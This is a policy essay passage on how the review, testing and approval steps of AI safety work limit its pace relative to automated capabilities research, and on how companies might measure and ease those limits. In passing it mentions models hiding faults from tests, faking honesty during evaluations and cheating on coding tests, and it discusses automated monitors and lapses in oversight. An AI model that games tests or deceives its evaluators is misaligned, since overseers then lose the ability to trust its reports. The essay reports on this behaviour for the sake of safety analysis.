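A company that ran ten projects at once, each with its own reviewers, would get about 40 results in six months instead of four. That would help a lot if the problems were separate, as the ten alignment failures mostly were. But the last ten projects could build on only three earlier rounds. If researchers learned in the third round that models had been hiding a fault from their tests, they couldn't go back and redesign the first round.

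Teams could prepare for several possible results. If each round had three possible outcomes, 40 parallel projects (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) could cover every path through four rounds. Agents could plausibly supply that much labour, but somebody would have to list the outcomes beforehand, and the most important result of a safety experiment may be one that nobody thought of.

They could also start the next round before anyone has checked the previous one. With six days of research per round, the research for four rounds would be finished on day 24. The last checks would be finished on day 64 if reviewers could handle all four rounds at once. If each result has an 80% chance of passing its checks, the chance that the first three all pass is only 51%, so about half the time some later work would rest on a mistake.

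That is a good bet for experiments on small models, because agents can easily redo six days of work, but a bad one when the next step is to give a more capable model wide access to the company's computers. If the assessment of that model turns out to be wrong, the model may already have helped train its successor.

### The temptation to skip the checks

Without any checks, the company in the example could do 30 rounds instead of four in six months. As research gets faster, the remaining human steps become the obvious thing to cut.

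Pistillo and colleagues call the result "handoff", in which companies first give agents the work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions. They cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's formula, making Claude infinitely fast would shorten those sessions by at most a factor of 1.25, while removing the wait would shorten them by a factor of 5. Some of the waiting must happen overnight, when people are not working, so it delays research less than these figures suggest. The waiting still gives companies a strong reason to let agents continue without human input.

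Much of the work of review has already moved from people to automated monitors. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's public figures that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. Reading so few could be reasonable if the monitors rarely miss anything serious. But nobody has published a test of whether the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss, and Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the steps that summarise flagged transcripts and pass them to people.

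People still set the broad direction of research and decide on releases. Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26% in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised. A plan that relies on careful human judgement in 2027 should allow for the possibility that there will be much less of it by then.

### Whether capabilities research has to wait too

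Slow steps would matter less if they also delayed the models that safety researchers are trying to keep up with. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses four things that could slow capabilities research: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time.

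Training is the most important slow process, and can take three months or more for a leading model. A team that needed a full training run in every round would complete only two rounds in six months, fewer than the safety team in the example. However, developers can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and more efficient methods need less training to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how much these workarounds can reduce the delay.

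Economists measure diminishing returns with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It compares how fast self-improving AI adds to the research workforce with how fast new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, based on limited data. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. During a 46-day safety round, AI would then advance as much as it does in about 15 months at today's pace.

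Limits on computing power or coordination may well prevent an explosion in AI progress. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't set off such an explosion. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, computing power is less of an obstacle. Phil Trammell, writing for the research group Epoch AI, adds that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. That would slow safety research as well.

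Capabilities research meets several of the same limits as safety work, but none of these involves waiting for an outsider's permission. A company can use a better model internally as soon as its own managers agree, whereas a safety claim that the public is supposed to rely on needs somebody independent to check it.

### Whether safety research falls behind

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation favours capabilities because they are easier to score than alignment. A model can fake honesty during a test in a way that it can't fake solving a hard maths problem. Alignment researchers also have to settle questions with no agreed answer, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Lermen somewhat overstates the contrast, since agents do cheat on coding tests. But users usually notice within days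 that a product doesn't work, and they may not notice so quickly that a model only seems honest.

Companies also have more reason to pay for capabilities than for alignment. OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its resources to aligning superintelligence, and Leike later accused it of not giving its alignment team the computing power it needed, according to Longterm Wiki.

By contrast, a lot of safety research, like the work on the ten alignment failures, needs less computing power, so extra labour may help it more. But there are exceptions. For example, Anthropic's interpretability researchers once suggested that finding every feature in a model could take more computing power than training it.

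Both arguments can be right, as a rough calculation shows. In Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. If the exponent for safety research is 0.8, because it depends less on computing power, ten times the labour makes capabilities research 3.5 times as fast and safety research 6.3 times as fast. But if steps that extra labour can't shorten take 20 days of a 100-day capabilities project and 40 days of a 100-day safety project, the capabilities project shrinks to about 43 days and the safety project only to about 50, even though the rest of the safety work speeds up more.

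With these numbers, both sides would gain equally if safety's slow steps took 32 days instead of 40. The 0.8 and the 20 days are guesses, so this break-even point is unreliable, but relatively small changes in checking and approval could determine which side gains more from the same agents.

### Comparing the responses

To compare ways of getting more rounds, suppose the 46-day round consists of 6 days of research, 10 of waiting for review, 20 of outside testing and 10 of approval.

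| Change | Days per round | Rounds in the critical period |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46 | 3.9 |
| More reviewers halve the wait for review | 41 | 4.4 |
| Decisions prepared in advance cut approval to 2 days | 38 | 4.7 |
| Results that are easier to check halve outside testing | 36 | 5.0 |
| All three | 23 | 7.8 |
| Capabilities progress at half speed, so the period lasts 360 days | 46 | 7.8 |
| A shortage of computing power doubles research time | 52 | 3.5 |

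A small increase in review capacity can greatly shorten waits if it arrives early. In the queue model from earlier, a team that receives 8 items a week and can clear 10 would halve its wait if it could clear 12. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that making development 30 times as fast could require 30 times as many hours of review, or more. A company can't hire and train that many reviewers partway through a six-month period.

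Even with more reviewers, a company couldn't read everything its AI agents write. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens of text a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else. Much of that text isn't worth reading, but the company would have to decide in advance what people see and test whether the summaries they get leave out anything important. It would also have to prepare its evaluations in advance.

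Preparing decisions in advance mainly speeds up sign-off. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that safety teams write a plan for using automated researchers, listing research agendas and experiments, and get the board to approve it before the agents are ready. The board could also decide in advance which test results would stop a release. Governments need even more notice. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want officials to prepare measures now and activate them when the evidence appears. A prepared decision saves little time if the evidence is of a kind nobody planned for.

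Reserving computing power relieves a shortage that affects both experiments and validation. In the example, it only prevents the fall from 3.9 rounds to 3.5, but a safety team with hundreds of ideas could lose far more without reserved computing power. The history of OpenAI's pledge suggests that promising a share isn't enough. Safety teams would need a say over particular chips, and outsiders would need to be able to check that the teams got them. Anthropic dropped this kind of check from METR's assessment.

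Researchers can save validation time, without needing anyone's permission, by favouring results that are easy to check. Leike notes that several parts of alignment research already have a usable measure, including weak-to-strong supervision and attempts to make a model misbehave. Where agents lack research taste, they could try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and repeat those experiments several times. But researchers may neglect problems that lack a good measure. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although much of its scalable oversight research was aimed at them. If the decisive problem is hard to measure, a company could spend all its rounds improving scores on other problems.

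Slowing capability progress is the only one of these responses that allows time for waiting, such as during a six-month study of users. Halving the speed of progress would give the company in the example as many rounds as all three improvements to checking and approval combined. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest, as one option, limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given time, which would also keep the steps in the stepwise plan small.

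A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could misuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except a favoured one. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), sees the need to build defences against dangerous AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is strongest for models that are already reliable enough to use for defence, and establishing that again requires someone to check them.

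The other responses don't need a rival's consent, so companies have little reason to delay them. A company that is ahead can also slow down a little without an agreement. With a three-month lead, it could complete about two more 46-day rounds before its rivals caught up, if nobody stole its models and it didn't use the lead for something else.

### Finding out which limit matters most

Companies need to know where the bottlenecks in their safety work are to choose well between these responses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects oversight. Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Several of the measures would also help to identify bottlenecks.

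| Possible limit | What to measure | What would suggest that it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labour | How much AI helps safety teams, compared with capabilities teams | Safety teams' output rises almost in step with their use of AI |
| Validation | Time that researchers spend on checking, and defects at each level of oversight | Checking takes up more of the week, or less-checked work has many more defects |
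| Computing power | How the company divides it between activities | Safety teams have experiments ready but get a small or shrinking share |
| Sign-off | Which actions AI may take without approval, and its part in major decisions | Finished work piles up at the steps reserved for people |

Surveys are one of the easiest measures to start with. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies the tools made each remaining person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Models have improved a lot since then, and without the same poll of capabilities teams, we can't tell whether alignment or capabilities work gained more. Linking defects to the amount of oversight would be more informative, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect it to take the most work of the measures aimed at oversight.

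None of the 14 measures directly records how long a finished safety fix waits before it protects anyone. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for incidents, which covers the time from an agent's action to a monitor's warning, then to human review, and finally to a remedy. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A faster monitor could have shortened the response by at most 15 minutes.

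Companies could keep the same kind of record for safety fixes, noting when researchers finish each fix, when others validate it, when someone approves it and when it is running everywhere it should. Agents could collect most of these dates from existing logs. The records would be most useful if companies started keeping them before the critical period, while there was still time to hire reviewers or change a procedure.
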